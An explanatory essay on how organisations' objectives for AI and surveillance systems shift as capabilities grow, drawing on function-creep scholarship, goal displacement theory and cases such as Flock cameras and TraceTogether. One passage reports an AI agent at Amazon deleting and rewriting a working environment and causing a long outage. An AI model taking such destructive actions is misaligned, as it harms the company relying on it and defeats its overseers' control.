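# How AI deployers' objectives change as capabilities grow, and whether oversight can anticipate it

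## What does it mean for a deployer's objective to change?

Suppose a city council approves a network of cameras that read number plates, so that the police can find stolen cars. Two years later the supplier adds software that recognises faces and clothing, and detectives begin to use the same network to trace people, first a missing child and later a witness who does not want to be found. The police now want something from the network that they did not want, or could not have had, when the council voted, even though the cameras have not malfunctioned and nobody has hacked them.

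Such changes are an old concern in the study of surveillance and public administration. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system can gain abilities after an organisation has adopted it. Before adoption, reviewers usually check whether the system is safe and lawful for the use the organisation has described. If the use changes, the review may no longer cover it. Even an accurate description of the use can mislead if the organisation's wider aims change.

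A *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, here the police force. A *developer* is the organisation that builds and trains the model, and a developer that uses its own models is also a deployer. A *capability* is something the system can do, including anything it gains from the tools, data and software around the model. The camera network gained a capability when the supplier updated the software, and it would have gained another without new software if the force had linked it to a database of driving-licence photographs. A *purpose* is what the deployer uses a particular system to do, such as find stolen cars. An *objective* is a wider aim that the purpose serves, such as solving crime.

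### Higher and lower goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of goals that makes the relation between purposes and objectives easier to see. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Whoever sets the goal is an "entity", which can be a person, a company, a government or a loose group such as a research community. Whatever the entity uses to reach the goal is a "system".

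Goals form a hierarchy. Operational goals are at the bottom, and are procedural and easy to check. Tactical goals sit above them, followed by strategic goals, which are long-term and hard to prove wrong when an entity sets them. Ideals are at the top and explain why the entity wants any of the rest. A purpose, as the term is used here, belongs towards the bottom and an objective towards the top. But a goal's level depends on whose perspective one takes. In an example from Chin and colleagues, hiring one driver is routine for a delivery company, but the job may be a strategic matter for the driver. Similarly, finding stolen cars might be the whole objective of a small camera unit but only one of dozens of purposes for the chief of police. A claim that an objective changed therefore has to specify whose objective it was and at what level.

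Entities also keep setting and resetting goals, and Chin and colleagues count the ability to do this as part of being in control. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport does well to change the route, or even the flight, to save the holiday. A retailer might change its range of products to improve its profits, or make a change to a much higher-level goal by closing all its shops and selling only online.

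New capacity can set off this resetting. When an entity can handle more of its environment, outcomes that once seemed out of reach become plausible aims, and its goals can shift. The paper compares this with personal wealth, which tends to widen what people try to do. It gives the modest AI example of a small manufacturer that can now put animated instruction videos on its website, which it previously lacked the resources to make. The paper also describes an opposite effect, in which a deployer that has paid a great deal for an AI system built around one goal may be reluctant to drop that goal because replacing the system would cost so much. These conceptual arguments and illustrations make it plausible that capability changes goals, but they don't measure how often the change reaches the upper levels.

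### Four kinds of change

The hierarchy makes it possible to separate four changes that people tend to run together.

The mildest change is a new means to an old purpose. For example, if thieves swap number plates, the police might adopt a model that also recognises a car's make, colour and dents. The new tool might make more mistakes or record more drivers, and a reviewer might well object to it, but the police's objective is still to find stolen cars.

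When detectives use the cameras to trace robbery suspects, the cameras serve a new purpose, but the force's objective is still to solve crimes. The cameras now affect a different group of people, whom the council never considered.

A changed objective goes further, because the aim itself is new. For example, a chief of police who wants fewer demonstrations might have officers use the cameras to record who attends them. An objective can also change while the system goes on doing the same thing. A council that installed speed cameras for road safety, and has come to depend on the fines, may start to place them where drivers are careless instead of where crashes happen, though the cameras themselves work as before. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a related drift, in which a system keeps its overall role but shifts increasingly towards one of its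 functions. A welfare office that both supports claimants and checks up on them could end up doing much more checking without adding any new function. It seems right to call this a changed objective if the office has become willing to give up more support in exchange for more control.

Sometimes nobody's aims change, but the decision passes to someone who already had different aims. US states' prescription databases began as tools for prescribing doctors. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, state laws later gave law enforcement access to the same data, and in many jurisdictions the databases now operate as criminal investigation databases. A decision can also pass, in practice, to software. Chin and colleagues describe organisations that take their strategic goals from AI-generated plans, which tend to favour things that are easy to measure over a short period, such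 as revenue and market share. The managers who sign these plans are still responsible for them, but if they never reject one, they are no longer choosing much themselves.

A change in a deployer's objective is different from drift in an AI system's own goals. Chin and colleagues recount that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote a working environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They treat this as a case of an AI system resetting some of the company's goals, and nobody at the company had wanted the result. In the camera example, however, the detectives get exactly what they want, and even a system that follows instructions perfectly would not prevent those instructions from changing.

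Different evidence would point to each of the four changes:

| Change | What stays the same | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New means to an old purpose | Purpose, objective and decision-maker | Staff run the same kinds of search and report the same kind of result, with different tools |
| New purpose, unchanged objective | Objective and decision-maker | Search logs show new reasons for searching, while leaders judge success as before |
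| Changed objective | Possibly everything about the system | Leaders alter budgets, targets or promotions, and accept losses on the old aim for the sake of the new one |
| Change in who decides | Possibly the system and its data | New laws, contracts or access agreements; different people sign off; managers stop rejecting what the software recommends |

The hardest distinction is between a new purpose and a changed objective, because a deployer can describe its objective as broadly as it likes. "Public safety" covers finding stolen cars, watching demonstrations and nearly everything else a police force might do. To tell the two apart, it helps to look at what the deployer gives up. If the chief takes officers off burglaries to watch demonstrations, "public safety" has become a poor description of the force's objective, even if the force still uses it officially.

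Stated and actual objectives can differ without anybody lying. Some goals are never stated. Chin and colleagues point out that the field of mathematics never formally adopted the goal of discovering mathematical truths, and that observers infer it from what mathematicians do. Other goals are replaced by the measures used to track them. A Dutch article on goal displacement in supervisory bodies, *Doelverschuiving binnen toezichthoudende organisaties typologie en optreden*, gives the example of police performance indicators that become ends in themselves. It also cites prisons where inmates in a weak social and economic position lose out on rehabilitation services, although they are no less likely to benefit, which suggests that the prisons are pursuing a narrower aim than the official one. AI advice could add to the problem. When an organisation adopts goals that an AI system recommends without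 checking them against its own priorities, Chin and colleagues expect its stated objectives to drift away from its real values, without any single decision being clearly wrong.

Some deployers conceal what they want, but inferring objectives from behaviour can also mislead. Cameras that look for stolen cars record thousands of drivers who have done nothing wrong. That doesn't show the police want those records, since they may only tolerate them.

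### Koops's definition of function creep

"Function creep" is the usual name for the gradual extension of a system beyond its first purpose. Hundreds of publications use the term every year, yet when the legal scholar Koops (2021) analysed it in *The concept of function creep*, he found no earlier paper on the concept itself. He related it to older ideas, including reverse adaptation (people adjusting their ends to the technical means they have) and ratchet effects, and defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

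A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything that someone could do with it. An online explainer titled *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even though a person could also crush a skull with it. For the cameras, the proper activity is whatever the council approved. The proper activity of general-purpose AI is harder to identify. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) discusses what the intended purpose of a system like ChatGPT could be, using a distinction from the philosophy of technology between techno-functions (the core technical operations), use-functions (what users can do with the system) and social functions (the roles it comes to play in society). A chatbot might go on producing text in the same way while its users turn from asking it for recipes to confiding in it. Whether its proper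 activity has changed depends on which kind of function is meant. EU law avoids this difficulty by relying largely on the "intended purpose" that the provider declares.

A change can be "imperceptibly transformative" even when it happens in full view, if people fail to see that it amounts to a transformation. Readers most easily get this part wrong because the word "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness, as Koops notes in the opening of the article, which The Living Library posted. Each step looks like a little more of the same (find the stolen car, find whoever drove it, find whoever was with the driver), but together the steps add up to a difference in kind. Koops describes this as a change that looks linear but is not. The prescription databases are a good example because state legislatures opened them to the police by explicit laws, and a patient could still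 fail to notice that a medical record had become a police record.

The change is "therewith" contestable because it is a change of kind that nobody treated as one, which gives people grounds to dispute it, though they may lose the dispute. A person who complains of function creep is objecting to the change and also asking for a debate about it that has not yet taken place.

The same point separates function creep from ordinary innovation, which also gives systems new uses. In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops explains that function creep causes concern both because of the change itself and because the change is not acknowledged as one that requires discussion. This seems to imply that the same software can be an innovation in one city, where the council debates using it to trace people and votes in favor, even if the decision is a bad one,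 and function creep in another, where the council lets the practice grow under the old approval.

The definition concerns what a system does, so it fits a new purpose much better than a changed objective. When the council moves its speed cameras to collect more fines, the cameras' proper activity arguably does not change.

### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems. An employer, for example, installs a system to control access to its grounds and later uses it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing face masks. Kornweitz sees this as normal because such systems "are built to be repurposed" and their flexibility is one of their main attractions. The term "creep" suggests that someone had the system's uses under control and then lost that control.

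*Position* (2026), a paper about software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, accepts that the risk of function creep applies to any neural network. Someone who holds the weights of an age estimator could train a new component on its internal features to identify people, and general-purpose vision models learn features that distinguish faces even when no one planned it. The paper nevertheless argues against classifying a system by what it could become. By that reasoning, an ordinary photograph would be biometric data, and no regulator has taken that view.

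Kornweitz also argues that those with power usually define a system's purpose, so complaints that a system has departed from its purpose take the norms of the powerful as their baseline. Some harms also occur without any change in what a system does. The UN's World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the Americans and retaliate. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the workers were still in danger because people could imagine the data being used that way.

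This last case falls outside Koops's definition. It is better understood as a feared change in who decides, which is one reason to keep that category separate. The question about power is also valid, so "proper activity" should always come with a record of who defined it and who had a say. But the claim that repurposing is normal is a weaker objection than it first appears, because Koops's definition does not require function creep to be rare. A change can be entirely predictable even if nobody acknowledged or discussed it. The claim does require abandoning the assumption, which Kornweitz calls the standard view, that a well-designed system will stay within its purpose unless something goes wrong.

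If repurposing is normal, much of it will be harmless or useful. Few people would object if the police looked for a missing child with cameras that the council had bought to find stolen cars. Kornweitz also gives a beneficial example, in which researchers used a system that assigned health risk scores to patients as evidence of its own racial bias. They showed that it used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need and so rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones. Medical device regulation offers a comparison. Manufacturers in the US can get a new device cleared by comparing it with an earlier one, and the small differences add up over successive devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, concludes that this creep benefits patients as well as companies wherever the evidence gives reasonable assurance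 that the new device is safe, since a rule that allowed only identical devices would allow no innovation. According to Kornweitz, Koops also leaves room for good changes by proposing that deployers regularly assess what a system is doing and, if that has changed, argue why the change is in line with what the system is supposed to do.

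## Why would a new capability give a deployer a new purpose?

A deployer can acquire new purposes without changing its values. Suppose the chief of the police force with the camera network will care about the same things next year as this year, in the same proportions. How hard they are to achieve may still change. When software makes a slow, unreliable or expensive task practical, a chief who used to ignore that task has a reason to take it up.

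### When a use becomes worth adopting

A simple rule describes a deployer of this kind. It adopts a purpose when

p × B − C − E > 0

Here p is the chance that the use succeeds, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the running cost. E is the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone detects and punishes the use multiplied by the deployer's resulting losses from fines, lawsuits or lost trust.

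All the police figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that searching the whole archive of footage for suspects and witnesses in old cases would be worth 50,000 a year to the force, after allowing for searches that find nothing. Human analysts would charge 400,000 a year to watch it all, so the force would lose 350,000 a year, and the chief never considers it. Then an AI system becomes able to do the same work for 30,000 a year. If there is no penalty, the force would now gain 20,000 a year, so searching the archive becomes a new purpose. If a reviewer had asked the chief a year earlier whether the force planned to search the archive, the chief would have truthfully said no.

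Better performance can also give a deployer a new purpose, even if the price stays the same. If a face-matching tool costs a police force 30,000 a year and would bring in 60,000 if it always worked, the force would lose 24,000 a year at a 10% success rate but gain 6,000 at 60%.

When the price of searching the archive drops from 400,000 to 30,000, every purpose worth between those amounts becomes worth paying for at once, including purposes nobody on the council had thought of. The law can deter some of these searches. A one-in-ten chance of paying 200,000 in damages would cancel the 20,000 gain in the example. The same legal risk made no practical difference when the work required human analysts, because the expense alone prevented the search.

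Estimates for location tracking show how much technology can lower the cost of surveillance. In *United States v. Jones*, five US Supreme Court justices wrote that tracking a person's public movements for 28 days with a GPS device violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other cases. Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* proposed a rule based on cost, using estimates of the hourly cost of the tracking methods at issue in *Jones* and two earlier cases (Soltani, 2014, *The Cost of Surveillance*). A GPS device was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow the suspect, according to IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*. Gizmodo's *It’s Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone* reports hourly costs of up to $275 for a covert car pursuit and as little as $0.04 for tracking a phone, a ratio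 of nearly 7,000 to one. Soltani concluded that expense used to give people an implicit protection against large-scale surveillance, and that cheap technology had essentially eliminated it. These estimates are more than a decade old and don't show what the police did with the savings, but they make it plausible that costs can fall far enough to make many uses affordable.

### One system, several purposes

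A new purpose costs even less when it can use a system the deployer already has. Suppose the council pays 500,000 for cameras, storage and software, and expects the recovery of stolen cars to be worth 600,000 over the life of the equipment. Checking parking permits would be worth only 40,000 over the same period, so no council would buy the network for that alone. Once the cameras are in place, permit checks need only 5,000 of extra software, for a net gain of 35,000. A manager can probably approve that 5,000 without a meeting, even though the council debated the original 500,000 at length.

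General-purpose AI makes this pattern more likely because a company pays once for the licence, the security review, the connection to its files and the staff training. After that, a new purpose may need only a new written instruction.

Small uses of a system can also outlast the large one that justified buying it. Fifteen uses that each yield 35,000 together bring in 525,000, which would cover a replacement camera network even if car theft stopped altogether. The council would then have lost its original reason for buying the cameras, but many people would still want to keep them.

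The rule assumes that the chief knows every possible use and what each is worth, which no real manager does. It also assumes that values stay fixed, so it can explain a new purpose under an unchanged objective but not a change in the objective itself.

### Fitting ends to means

The broadest account of how objectives change is reverse adaptation, which the political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It begins with a general aim, such as mobility. People come to think of that aim in terms of one instrument, so they want a car, and therefore support roads and everything else that keeps cars running. The ways of measuring success then narrow the aim further. Winner's example is the multiple-choice test for US college entrance, which a computer could score but did not measure writing. An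 official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would not value writing if the test did not require it.

Standards can spread in the same way from work they suit to activities they don't. Winner mentions speed-reading courses, which treat reading as taking in as much information per minute as possible and leave no room to stop and think. A hospital that buys AI to write up consultations could make a similar mistake if it began to judge doctors by how quickly a consultation produces a complete record.

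Winner was most interested in large organisations built around a technology. The people who run them may try to control their markets or the politicians who regulate them. They may promote the needs they serve, or find a crisis that justifies expansion. They may also look for a new mission that suits what they can already do, as NASA did after it landed astronauts on the moon. The agency proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, asteroid colonies and journeys to several planets. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not let such a capable team fall apart.

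A company with general-purpose AI can easily begin a similar search for a mission. NASA's managers needed missions that required spacecraft or aircraft, and the number of those is limited. The head of a company's AI department has a budget and staff to defend, and can offer something to nearly every other department. If senior managers then start asking whether each plan uses AI, the technology has begun to shape the company's aims.

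Winner supported all this with examples rather than counts. He wrote that the patterns were not universal and that people also choose means to suit their ends. He suggested testing this by calculating how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits each account, but he did not carry out the test.

### When the procedure becomes the aim

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who follow rules so faithfully that following them becomes the point of the job. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who had applied for US citizenship. Officials held that Balchen's time in Antarctica with an American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous US residence he needed.

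Sociologists call this goal displacement. *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist David Sills, describes how it usually happens. An organisation sets up procedures to reach its goals, and the people who carry them out come to treat the procedures as ends in themselves. Sills also points to motives that have little to do with rules. Union leaders, for example, may put their own position first because they do not want to go back to the workbench, and groups of workers may agree to produce less than managers want.

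AI reduces the work each procedure takes, so an organisation can have many more of them. A benefits office that could check only one claim in fifty by hand might use AI to check every claim each week. Caseworkers then spend their days clearing alerts, managers count how many each person clears, and clearing alerts gradually becomes the office's purpose, although no one decided that it mattered more than paying people the right amount. AI could also have the opposite effect. A language model can consider the reason for a rule and flag a case like Balchen's to a human official, if the deployer sets it up to do so. Merton's officials could also consider the reason for a rule, but their incentives discouraged them from doing so.

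### When an organisation reaches its goal

Success can unsettle an organisation as much as failure. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which ran the March of Dimes appeal, existed to defeat polio, and by the mid-1950s researchers had developed effective vaccines with its support. Sills had been studying the foundation's volunteers, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. Its last chapter, according to a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, considered what happens to an organisation that has already fulfilled its function.

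EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* dates the foundation's change of purpose to 1958 and lists the new concerns as premature births, birth defects and infant mortality, although the foundation's early plans also included arthritis. In a January 1960 newspaper column, reproduced in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960), Eleanor Roosevelt noted that the foundation still had polio patients to care for but felt it should also move into new fields. Arthritis and birth defects have little in common medically with polio, but a national network of experienced volunteers could raise money to fight all three.

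Sills called this goal succession, and it does not always work. *Voluntary Associations* compares four organisations whose circumstances changed:

| Organisation | Original goal | What changed | New or added goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American National Red Cross | Relieve suffering in wars and other disasters | The world wars ended, leaving it too large for disaster relief alone | Public health work, blood donation | Grew in size and influence |
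| Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) | Improve young men's spiritual, mental and social condition | Society became more secular | More sport and social activity, less evangelism | Admitted boys, women and non-Protestants |
| Townsend Organization | National pensions to relieve the Depression | The Depression ended and private pensions spread | Recreation for the elderly, retail sales | Membership fell sharply |
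| Woman's Christian Temperance Union | Encourage abstinence from alcohol | Middle-class attitudes to drinking relaxed | Moral criticism of the new middle class | Went into retreat |

Other groups disband. The Sons of Liberty, who organised against British rule in the American colonies, did so once the revolution had achieved their aims.

The Red Cross is the closest parallel to an AI deployer, because it had more capacity than its old task required. AI can create spare capacity quickly. If a tax authority sets up a team to clear a ten-year backlog of returns and the software finishes in six months, the authority is left with a trained team, a working system and access to everyone's records, but no task for them. It could close the team, but the team's members are likely to suggest other work for it.

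### Solutions that look for problems

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, drop the assumption, shared by each account so far, that an organisation at least starts out knowing what it wants. Drawing on seven studies of universities, they described organisations they called organised anarchies. These have inconsistent preferences and do not fully understand how their own work gets done, and different people take part in different decisions. They often act first and discover what they want by doing so.

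In Cohen and colleagues' garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision flow through an organisation more or less independently. A meeting is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution is somebody's product, and may exist before anyone has the problem it solves. Their example is the computer. A university may use one for its payroll, but the computer was already "an answer actively looking for a question" before the university identified that need.

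They also built a simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each decision-maker puts energy into one choice at a time, picking whichever available choice is closest to completion. Problems attach to choices in a similar way. The organisation reaches a decision once the effective energy spent on a choice covers the needs of all the problems attached to it. The decision-makers supply 110 units of energy in total, but a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 reduces this to 66 effective units, exactly what the problems need under the heaviest load.

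One way to represent AI here is as a higher coefficient. At 0.9, the same people would produce 99 units of useful work, leaving 33 to spare even under the heaviest load for problems that nobody had yet brought to a meeting. But the simulation does not test the idea about computers looking for questions, because Cohen and colleagues described solutions attaching to particular problems only in words and simulated just an overall rate at which solutions arrive. They also said that their theory covers part of what almost any organisation does, but never all of it.

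Medicine provides better evidence that people look for problems to solve with a technology they already have, and that they often fail to find any. In *When means become ends*, Hofmann names three techniques that had no clear medical use at first: nuclear magnetic resonance, impedance analysis and optical spectral analysis. Investors spent millions of dollars looking for medical applications, but only magnetic resonance, which became MRI scanning, succeeded. Outside medicine, ISDN, a digital telephone service, attracted little interest for years until the internet gave people a reason to want it.

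General-purpose AI is an extreme case of a technology acquired before its purpose is known, because it has so many plausible uses. When a company buys licences for all its staff and then asks every department to suggest uses, it has bought the system before deciding what it is for. A reviewer who asks about the system's purpose will find that the answer depends on who happened to suggest uses. As with the medical techniques, many of these uses will probably come to nothing.

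### Rivals, crises and new leaders

Competition can make a use of AI worth adopting when it otherwise would not be. Suppose an insurer could use AI to assess customers from their social media posts, and that doing so would save 20,000 a year and cost 30,000. The insurer would be better off not doing it. But if a competitor starts doing it and would take 25,000 of the insurer's business unless the insurer did the same, adopting the practice leaves the insurer 15,000 better off than not adopting it (20,000 + 25,000 − 30,000). Its managers might dislike the practice as much as before. If rivals are only winning customers from each other, all of them could end up worse off than if none had started.

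Rivals can also give each other reasons to expand. Winner describes defence establishments on two continents that each justified their growth by pointing to the other's. This differs from ordinary competition because each side may welcome the other's expansion as an argument for its own budget.

Crises make speed more valuable and can weaken the people who would normally object. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that governments threatened by civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers value speed, scale and autonomy in military systems more. These governments may therefore grant AI systems riskier permissions, such as access to sensitive data, the power to issue commands or the freedom to act without human approval. They think the case is strongest in fragile states with long wars, where officials are scarce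 and AI could fill administrative, intelligence and decision-making posts. Their main concern is an AI system that pursues its own aims, but the same permissions would also let a government use a perfectly obedient system for things it had not previously attempted.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to quantify it. They say empirical study is needed on both whether conflict creates a sense of threat and whether that sense of threat leads to wider permissions. Conflict might instead make commanders more careful, since an unpredictable system could lose them a battle. A government might also keep humans able to override the system, or find that AI strengthens its institutions. The paper is therefore useful for understanding how a crisis could loosen limits on AI, but it is weak evidence that crises usually do. Even when limits loosen during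 a crisis, the crisis may not be the cause. Winner argues that organisations sometimes publicise a threat or shortage selectively to justify growth they already wanted, and they often control the information an outsider would need to check their claims.

New owners and leaders can change what a system is for even if nothing else changes. Suppose a factory owner uses AI cameras to look for safety hazards, and would never use them to see which workers talk to union organisers. A buyer who values that information at 15,000 a year, and can get it for an extra 5,000, has a reason to start collecting it as soon as the sale goes through. The capability makes it cheap to act on a wish the new owner already had. AI may also reduce the number of employees whose cooperation the owner needs.

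Evidence on this last cause is limited. Cohen and colleagues note that participants in decisions come and go, but they are referring more to shifts in people's attention than to changes in leadership. *Voluntary Associations* cites the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who argued that an organised minority can impose its own idea of success as long as the other members disagree about what success means. A new leader may therefore find it easier to redirect an organisation with a vague objective, because there is no agreed aim to visibly abandon.

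### Is this technological determinism?

Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, think that a technology spreads only when people take it up for their own reasons, and that people usually change it when they do. The spread of surveillance therefore needs explaining. They note that people often think of surveillance creep in terms of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, and they cite Winner as an example of this approach. On the determinist view, cameras spread from banks to shops and streets because nobody resisted, and only resistance needs explaining. An account in which cheaper software leads to new purposes can sound determinist too, if it leaves out people's reasons for adopting the software.

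Their main case is the Danish police DNA database. It opened in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let the police register burglars. But the police on the island of Bornholm had what they called an epidemic of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the saliva on a cigarette end or a soft-drink bottle, which burglars tended to leave behind. The law also had a gap that let the police store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. So the Bornholm police stored the traces and compared them with samples from people they later charged with burglary.

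One suspect matched four stored traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other forces copied the method. Police in Copenhagen adapted it to link cannabis dealers to the stalls they abandoned during raids. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all its other profiles combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too.

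The adoption rule fits this case quite well. The laboratory technique raised the chance of success, the burglaries supplied the benefit, and the gap in the law kept the expected penalty low. But the rule does not explain why officers on Bornholm were the ones to put these together, since every Danish force had the same technique and the same law.

A plan to link the DNA databases of all EU countries went much less smoothly, even though the technology was available and governments had committed to the new purpose. Seven countries signed a treaty in 2005, important parts of it became EU law in 2008, and the network was due to be ready in August 2011. Some countries had no database, and some governments struggled to find a majority for the necessary laws. DNA profiles from different countries overlapped only in part, which risked false matches, and many countries had written their own software,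 which was incompatible with other countries' systems. Five years after the deadline, the network worked only in part, and the Danish database was still not fully connected.

Bøge and Lauritsen also summarise work by Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep to inventive users, technologies open to more than one interpretation, and shifts in the "moral terrain" once surveillance is in place. The last of these is close to what Winner describes, since people come to accept a use because they have grown accustomed to the system, and this can happen without the technology having a will of its own.

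Hofmann also objects on moral grounds that if people believe a technology dictates their choices, they stop taking responsibility for them and stop assessing the technology. Its spread then looks inevitable because nobody tried to prevent it. Hofmann still accepts that experience from many countries points to a regular pattern. For example, once doctors have ultrasound, they tend to use it for purposes beyond those people discussed when introducing it. Expecting this is consistent with holding the doctors responsible.

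Winner anticipated part of the complaint. He said that someone was at the wheel, but that the relation between the driver and the car was less straightforward than people assume. He can still be criticized for often writing that systems seek missions or discover crises. It should always be possible to say which managers, contractors or politicians did so, and an explanation that can't name them is incomplete.

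The adoption rule has a different weakness. If a force ignores a cheap and useful tool, a defender of the rule can always say that some hidden cost or penalty was too high, and with enough hidden costs the rule would fit any outcome. The rule is informative only if someone estimates the costs, benefits and penalties before seeing what the deployer does.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in the timing they lead one to expect, and in what should happen to the original aim.

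| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost or better performance | Deployers adopt soon after the improvement, and leaders already valued the result | The new use begins with no change in cost, performance or penalties |
| Shared fixed costs | New uses follow the purchase, and could not have paid for a system of their own | Deployers buy a separate system for the new use |
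| Reverse adaptation | Leaders restate their aims in terms that suit the system, and give up some of the old aim | Leaders replace the system when it stops serving the old aim |
| Goal displacement | Staff keep to the procedure even where it plainly defeats its purpose | Staff drop the procedure once they see that it fails |
| Goal succession | A new goal appears once the old one is met or loses support, while the staff and structure remain | The organisation closes, or chose the new goal long before |
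| Garbage can | The purchase comes before any stated problem, and the reasons vary with who attends | Staff described the problem first and compared several solutions |
| Rivalry | Deployers adopt after their competitors do, and those without competitors lag behind | Monopolies adopt just as quickly |
| Crisis | Permissions widen after the crisis begins and narrow when it ends | The plans predate the crisis, or leaders become more cautious |
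| New owners or leaders | The use changes soon after the handover, on much the same system | The use was already growing under the previous leaders |
| Users and resistance | Similar organisations with the same technology diverge, and new uses stall where laws, data or staff do not fit | The use spreads at the same pace regardless of local law and politics |

Several of these causes can operate together. If permissions widen in a war and then stay wide, for example, the crisis explains only why they widened. Shared fixed costs might explain why they stay wide, since by then the government has paid for the system and peacetime uses cost little to add.

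Timing can also rule out explanations. On Bornholm, the burglaries came before the search for a tool, which counts against the garbage can model in that case. Goal succession doesn't fit either, because the database was only months old and police still had plenty of serious crimes to solve with it. Shared fixed costs fit much better, because the Danish state had already built the database and the island's police only had to send in the cigarette ends.

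## Have governments and police used AI systems for purposes they did not start with?

Yes, thousands of American towns closely resemble the imaginary council that bought cameras to find stolen cars. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplies police with number-plate cameras, and some forces have used them to look for immigrants, protesters and people on foot. Journalists have reported that governments in Singapore, Israel and the United States have also used systems for purposes other than those first stated.

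| System | Purpose first stated | Capability added | Later purpose | Who decided | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras (US) | Find stolen cars and suspects' vehicles | National data sharing; searches in plain language | Immigration and protest searches; finding people on foot | Police forces and individual officers, often from other states | Records requests for search logs |
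| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Trace the contacts of people with COVID-19 | Hardly any, though far more people came to carry it | Criminal investigation | Police, under an older law | A minister's answer in parliament |
| Lavender (Israel), as reported | Help analysts identify militants | Automatic scoring of most people in Gaza | Supply bombing targets, including junior militants | Military commanders | Intelligence officers who spoke to a journalist |
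| Project Maven (US) | Label objects in drone video | More kinds of data; software for planning strikes | Help to select targets and run operations | The Defense Department | Press reports, then official statements |

In each case, a new capability might have given the deployer a new goal, or might only have made an existing goal practical. The decision to adopt the system can look the same either way. But if people in the organisation were already asking for the result, or were getting small amounts of it by hand, then the goal existed before the capability.

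### Flock: from cars to people

Flock's cameras photograph the back of each passing car, and software records the plate, make, model and colour. Police praise the cameras for helping them find stolen cars and suspects, according to NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026). Stanley (2022) wrote in *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that Flock was already aiming to move into ordinary video and expand its AI image recognition. A council that bought cameras after that could have known roughly how the product would develop.

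In February 2025 Flock Safety launched FreeForm, which lets an officer search by typing a description instead of a plate number. The company's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) presented it as a search for vehicles, such as a blue SUV with a racing stripe. The current product page, *Flock FreeForm*, also advertises searches for people, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", and alerts to staff when a possible match appears. The results for people come from video feeds, and the company says FreeForm does not use facial recognition. Some of Flock's video cameras, sold under the name Condor, can pick out a person and follow their movements, according to WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*.

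Police have used Flock's search feature to look for people at least hundreds of times, according to search data that the technology news site 404 Media reviewed for *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Officers searched for a "person on skateboard" and for a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, and sometimes included a person's race or signs of their politics. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this a bait-and-switch in remarks that appear in Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*. He compared it to buying a smoke detector and later learning that it had recorded every conversation in the house.

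Detectives have always searched for people from descriptions, such as a man in a particular hat, by knocking on doors and watching hours of tape. FreeForm reduced the labour. An operator at a police centre in Elk Grove, quoted on Flock's product page, used to look through as many as 6,000 images for one car and can now get three with a click. The police seem to have had this goal already and found it easier to pursue, although the residents who had agreed to a plate reader got something quite different.

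### Immigration searches on other cities' cameras

Flock's customers can let other agencies search their cameras, and many do. In an audit for *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026), the police department of Woodburn, a small city in Oregon, found that 4,734 agencies ran 3,318,618 searches that included the city's network between January and November 2025. Oregon agencies accounted for 0.78% of these searches and agencies in other states for 99.04%. Nearly all the searches covered many networks at once, and only 306 targeted Woodburn alone. In September and October, fewer than one search in 200 returned anything from Woodburn's cameras. The total therefore doesn't measure how often outsiders found a Woodburn driver, but it shows that the city had lost any practical say over what people used its cameras for.

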